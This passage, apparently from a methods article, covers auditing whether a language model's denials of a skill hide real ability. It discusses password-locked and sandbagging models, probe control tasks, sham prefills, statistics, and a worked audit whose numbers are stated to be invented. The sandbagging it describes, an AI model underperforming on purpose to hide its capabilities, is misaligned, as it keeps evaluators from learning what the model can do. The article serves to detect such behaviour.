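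Niyigaba and colleagues' measurements suggest that declining to answer and answering badly also differ inside the model. In Mistral-24B and Qwen3-32B, instructions to answer badly reduced measured coordination among attention heads by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while an instruction never to answer reduced it by only 0.02 to 0.18. The heads that help undo one kind of failure may therefore not help undo the other. However, these models were following instructions, and a denial that comes from post-training might differ from both.

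Even for sandbagging, locked models may be easier to unlock than models whose sandbagging arose naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they trained their models specifically to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to elicit. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that reasons about holding back might resist elicitation in ways that theirs did not. Both of the hidden-skill models in their main game came from Llama 3.3 70B, and only one team searched for them, so the results cannot be used to estimate any method's error rate.

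### What a falsely denying test model would need

To measure how the methods do on false denials, researchers could change the recipe for a locked model so that it denies the task openly when the password is missing:

D = {(x, denial)} ∪ {(password + x + password, original answer)}

The requests x would be permitted and harmless, such as letter counts for French number names. The denials would need varied wording, because a model that had learned one fixed sentence might be unusually easy to unlock. Some models should deny a whole skill and others only one subject, since Cedar and Oak responded so differently to training on other tasks. The researchers would also have to check that each model still did matched tasks as well as before, and that its score with the password was close to the original model's. Otherwise the training could have damaged the skill as well as hiding it, as happened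 with Oak.

Testing a method only on models that have the skill could show how often it misses the skill, but not how often it gives the skill to a model that lacked it. Measuring that requires models that can't do the task and say so in the same words as the models that can. Researchers could invent a language with its own number names, teach the names to ten copies of a model and withhold them from ten others, then train all twenty to say that they cannot count the letters in those names. An auditor who didn't know which copies had learned the names would run the feasibility test on each.

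The experiment would measure false negatives on the copies that have the skill and false positives on the copies that lack it. Newly taught names may be easier or harder to elicit than knowledge from pre-training, so the experiment should also include models that deny having an ordinary skill, such as counting letters in French. Twenty copies would give only rough estimates. Even if the auditor found the skill in none of the ten copies that lack it, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

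## Controls and a worked audit

An ordinary model has no password that reveals its real skill to an auditor. If the model draws a bomb after a prefill, the auditor has to rule out other explanations, such as that the prefill supplied the drawing or that the scoring was too generous. Researchers who train probes to read information from a model's activations faced the same problem years ago, and their controls also apply to a feasibility test.

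### What a probe can learn by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The probes assigned each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or adjective. A linear probe, the simplest kind, was correct 97.2% of the time. It may have extracted the tags from ELMo's activations, or it may have learned to tag words by itself from the nearly 40,000 tagged sentences it was trained on.

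To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang gave the probes a control task. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always be tag 17. ELMo's training could not have taught it these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

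| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags. But the large one could memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang also ran the probes on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors. The linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words on ELMo.

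Control tasks can also give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity, which is the gap between those scores, would rank it last among the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task, because they help the probe identify the word, which it needs to know to look up the random tag. A control score can therefore include some of the help from activations that it is supposed to exclude. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers description length as an alternative. Excess description length applies the same idea to fine-tuning.

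### Facts from a model that knows none

Prompts can also learn a task. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied methods that search for the prompt that best gets facts out of BERT, a model that fills in blanks such as "Dante was born in ___". The methods tune the prompt on some facts and test it on others. The paper's own method, OptiPrompt, tunes a list of numbers in place of words, while an older one, AutoPrompt, searches for words.

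As a control, the researchers ran the same methods on a copy of BERT with random weights, which contained no facts at all.

| Method | Trained BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 51.9% | 19.8% |

OptiPrompt elicited correct answers for a fifth of the facts from a model that contained none of them, mostly by learning the most common answer to each kind of question. For instance, the answer to 72% of the questions about continents was Antarctica. The tuned prompts also biased the trained model toward common answers, and both methods led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

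AutoPrompt scored zero on the random model because that model was too hard to steer, so the control underestimated how much the method could learn from its training facts. On the trained BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six kinds of question.

Zhong and colleagues then split the facts into those that simple models could predict from the training data and those they could not. OptiPrompt beat handwritten prompts by 34.1 points on the predictable facts and by 8.7 on the others. An auditor who trains a model on the birth years of some botanists and tests it on other botanists can make the same split to see how much of the gain comes from years that are easy to guess.

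*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalizes this kind of control. It recommends running any analysis method on a system known to lack the mechanism in question, to see whether the method detects one anyway. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

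### Five comparisons for a feasibility test

| Comparison | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| The same method on matched tasks that the model accepts | The method improves every drawing |
| A sham intervention on the denied tasks | Any interruption would have ended the denial |
| The same method on a model known to lack the skill | The method supplies the drawing |
| Truly impossible tasks | The model makes up a result and the scoring accepts it |
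| An unlike method on the same denied tasks | The success is a quirk of one method |

A sham for the prefill "Here is the drawing:" might be "About your last message:", which is about as long but does not accept the task. The equivalent shams are shuffled answers for few-shot examples and random directions for ablation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) scales its random directions to the size of the real intervention, and *PRISM* (2026) adds a direction computed from shuffled labels. The sham needs as much tuning as the real intervention. If an auditor tries ten openings and keeps the best one but writes only one sham, the comparison favors the real prefill. A sham that works as well as the real prefill changes the explanation of the denial, but the drawings it produces still count as evidence that the model can draw.

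The control model, which lacks the skill, should still be able to use any help it gets. A language model with random weights would fail every drawing test, so even a prefill containing half a drawing of a bomb would appear to give no help. A small model that accepts the request but draws badly is a more demanding control. It may still miss a hint that a better model could use, such as a mention of a burning fuse, so the auditor also has to read the prefill for hints.

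*ImpossibleBench* (2025) points out that any pass on an impossible task is illegitimate by construction. For drawings, an auditor could ask the model to copy an attached sketch, attach nothing, and compare the result with a sketch the model was never given. The test set also needs requests that look impossible but aren't, such as one that has no sketch attached but describes it in words. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) combines 169 impossible questions with 48 answerable ones, 36 of which resemble the impossible kind. Without the answerable questions, a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

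Repeated failure does not show that a task is impossible. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 computer tasks that no AI agent had passed honestly. For 78 of them, a reference solution worked and the task passed the other checks. The other 47 had to be repaired, excluded or labelled "unresolved".

Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Two prefills with different wording are almost the same method. Prefilling and fine-tuning have little in common, so the same quirk is unlikely to explain success with both. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because any method can miss a skill the model has. Ablation, for example, can fail because other parts of the model compensate for the deletion.

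### Setting up the audit

The audit described below, including all its numbers, is invented. A model says it cannot draw certain subjects in text characters, although it draws others. The auditor collects 100 subjects that the model has said it cannot draw, such as a bomb and a skull, and pairs each one with a subject of similar outline that it does draw, such as a teapot and a balloon. The model gives one answer per subject in each condition.

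The auditor chooses the denied subjects in one run and measures the unaided success rate in a new one. The rate in the first run is zero because the auditor kept only the subjects that drew a denial. If some denials vary randomly between runs, a second attempt would look like an improvement even without help.

Two raters judge the drawings without knowing the subject or the condition. For each drawing, each rater picks a subject from a list of 20, and the drawing succeeds only if both pick correctly. If both guessed at random, this would happen once in 400 drawings. Software removes all ordinary words from an answer before the raters see it, since a model could otherwise draw a circle and write BOMB underneath. The auditor also tests the scoring on good drawings made by a person, which should pass, and on empty answers, which should fail. The Terminal-Bench tasks have equivalent checks, one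 with a reference solution and one with an agent that does nothing.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring every output by the same criteria. The prompts may differ when the purpose is to find out what a model can do. If an automatic grader replaces the raters, evaluators should check it against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance also warns that elicitation can overfit, and asks evaluators to record each change to the procedure, with its reason and effect. In the drawing audit, the auditor therefore tries prefills on ten spare subjects, then picks one prefill and keeps it unchanged for the real test.

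### How many subjects, and when to stop

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of items N needed to compare two conditions on the same items:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ² is the variance of the difference on a single item. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

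Suppose the auditor wants to detect a rise from 4% to 24% on the denied subjects. If the two results on each subject are unrelated, σ² is about 0.22, and roughly 44 subjects are enough. Detecting a fall from 74% to 69% on the matched subjects takes about 640, even if the two results have a correlation of 0.5. One hundred pairs are therefore more than enough for the main question, but too few to rule out slight damage from the prefill.

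The formula assumes that the subjects are independent. If the list contains 20 families of five similar subjects, such as five kinds of bomb, the results within a family will tend to agree. The required number of subjects grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) · r, where m is the size of a family and r is the correlation within it. With m = 5 and r = 0.3 the factor is 2.2, so 100 subjects give about as much information as 45 independent ones. In one of Kotawala's comparisons between two models, this correction raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

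The auditor also has to decide when to stop testing. Checking after every ten subjects and stopping at the first significant result would give a false positive about 19% of the time over 100 subjects, not 5%. Kotawala describes tests that allow continuous checking, but in one application they needed about twice as many items. It is simpler to run all 100 subjects and analyse them once.

Finally, the auditor sets the smallest effect that will count. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of how the order of options affects a model's choices, set a significance level of 1% and a minimum effect of 5 points before computing the results. For the drawing audit, the auditor requires a gain of at least 20 points after allowing for the matched subjects.

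### The results

| Condition | Denied subjects | Matched subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 4% | 74% |
| Prefill | 71% | 73% |
| Sham prefill | 6% | Not run |
| Light fine-tuning | 88% | 86% |
| Weaker model, no help | 9% | Not run |
| Weaker model, prefill | 12% | Not run |

The prefill raises success on the denied subjects by 67 points. Part of that could be a general effect on drawing, which the matched subjects measure, because there the model has no denial to overcome. Subtracting one change from the other gives the difference in differences:

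(71 − 4) − (73 − 74) = 67 − (−1) = 68 points

The matched subjects got slightly worse, so a general improvement in drawing does not explain the gain. The calculation assumes the prefill affects the drawing itself equally in both sets.

The other controls support the same conclusion. The sham prefill raised the score by only 2 points, so interrupting the model was not enough to improve its score much. The weaker model started at 9%, higher than the model under audit, because it accepted the requests and occasionally drew something recognisable. The real prefill raised its score by 3 points, which is some evidence that the prefill itself contains little help with drawing.

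The auditor also included 20 requests to copy a sketch that was not attached. After the prefill, the model drew something in 17 cases, so the prefill clearly makes it attempt a task it cannot do. None of the drawings matched the hidden sketch, and the scoring passed none of them. With only 20 requests, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Testing the pairs

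McNemar's test, which the referee in the sandbagging game used, suits these results because the model tries the same subjects in both conditions. The denied subjects might divide as follows:

| | Success with prefill | Failure with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help | 2 | 2 |
| Failure without help | 69 | 27 |

The test counts only the 71 subjects whose result changed, and the prefill did better on 69 of them. If these were coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 10¹⁸ audits. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026) notes for a comparison of two language models, pairing the results also controls for item difficulty, because each item is compared with itself.

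The test has several versions. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), for example, uses the exact coin-toss calculation when fewer than 25 results changed and an approximation otherwise. The choice can matter in a close case. Kotawala describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, where one version gives a probability of 4.9% and the exact version gives 5.4%. With a 5% threshold, an auditor who chose the version after seeing the results could therefore determine the verdict.

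The auditor should also compare the prefill with the sham directly. Finding that only the prefill beats no help is weaker evidence, because the sham might have narrowly missed significance. If both succeeded on five subjects, the prefill alone succeeded on 66 and the sham alone on one, which is enough to show that the prefill works better than the sham.

McNemar's test compares two conditions on one set of subjects, so it can't test the difference in differences, which is 68 points here. The auditor can instead use a bootstrap, which draws 100 subject pairs at random with repeats allowed, recalculates the difference in differences, and repeats the process several thousand times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. If 15 of the matched subjects changed their result and the two sets are otherwise unrelated, the interval is roughly 68 ± 13 points, far above the 20 that the auditor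 required.

### The extra points from fine-tuning

For the second method, the auditor trained the model on 50 drawings of everyday objects that appear in neither set. The model then drew 88% of the denied subjects, 14 points more than it had drawn of the matched subjects without help. This result does not establish that the model could already draw this well before training and had been holding back everywhere.

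But scores on the matched subjects also rose, from 74% to 86%. The model had never denied being able to draw those, so removing a denial cannot explain the 12-point gain. The training may have taught the model to draw better or to lay out its lines more neatly, or it may have led the model to use ability it already had, as could have happened with the honest models that improved in the sandbagging game. Each explanation fits the same scores, so the scores are not evidence that the model could already draw at that level. The remaining 2-point difference, between 88% and 86%, is well within sampling error.

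The difference in differences for fine-tuning is (88 − 4) − (86 − 74) = 72 points, close to the 68 from prefilling. The two methods give similar estimates of the denial's effect, although their raw scores on the denied subjects differ by 17 points. The auditor should report 71% as the rate with the original weights and, separately, 88% as the score of the fine-tuned copy.

### If the matched subjects are easier

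The raters recognised 71 drawings of subjects the model had said it could not draw. The main finding rests on those drawings, so it would hold even if teapots are easier to draw than bombs.

The objection is stronger against the comparison. If a prefill helps only with difficult drawings, its effect would hardly show on an easy set, so it could look harmless on the matched subjects even though it had supplied part of the skill. Scores on the matched subjects had room to rise by 26 points, and the prefill did not raise them, which is evidence against the objection but does not refute it.

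Difficulty also matters when the model does badly on the denied subjects. Suppose a capable model draws 90% of easy subjects and 40% of hard ones. It would score 74% on a matched set with 68 easy and 32 hard subjects, but 55% on a denied set with 30 easy and 70 hard ones. An auditor who saw 55% after a prefill might attribute the 19-point gap to a lingering effect of the denial, although the difference in difficulty accounts for all of it.

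The auditor can measure difficulty with other language models, as long as they accept every subject, because their denials would otherwise count as difficulty. If the weaker model drew 9% of the denied subjects and 30% of the matched ones without help, the matched set would be easier. With results from several language models, a statistical model can estimate each subject's difficulty separately from each language model's ability. NIST, the US standards institute, has shown how to do this with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

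The auditor can then compare denied and matched subjects of the same difficulty. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that could have scored well just by recognising where in a chain of reasoning an activation came from. It compares them with probes whose labels were shuffled only among activations from the same position. The real probes did better in all 50 cases.

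Choosing a control task closer to the one the model said it couldn't do may give better evidence than any statistics. For example, a round Christmas bauble on a string is nearly the same picture as a round bomb with a fuse. If the model draws the bauble but says it can't draw the bomb, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

### Wording for four verdicts

The auditor should write the conditions for each verdict before the test, along with the sentence that will report it.

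| Verdict | When it applies | Example wording |
|---|---|---|
| Shown feasible | The original weights succeed well above chance, and the controls exclude supplied or made-up answers | "With its original weights and the opening 'Here is the drawing:', the model drew 71 of 100 subjects it had said it could not draw." |
| Probably feasible | Success is clear, but one serious rival explanation remains | "After training on 50 other drawings, the model drew 88 of 100 denied subjects. The training may have supplied part of the skill." |
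| Undetermined | The test could not separate the explanations | "The model drew 30 of 100 denied subjects, but a model known to draw badly did almost as well with the same help." |
| Not shown | The methods left matched tasks intact, the test was large enough, and the denied tasks still failed | "The model drew none of the 100 denied subjects with any of three methods, which did not harm its other drawings." |

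The verdict in the invented audit is "shown feasible". It would have been only "probably feasible" if the prefill had failed and fine-tuning alone had succeeded. The verdict is also "undetermined" if the method ruins the matched drawings or the test has too few subjects.

A verdict of "not shown" applies only to the methods and number of tries used, so the report should state both. The auditor should not shorten the verdict to "the model cannot draw these subjects", because another method might still succeed.
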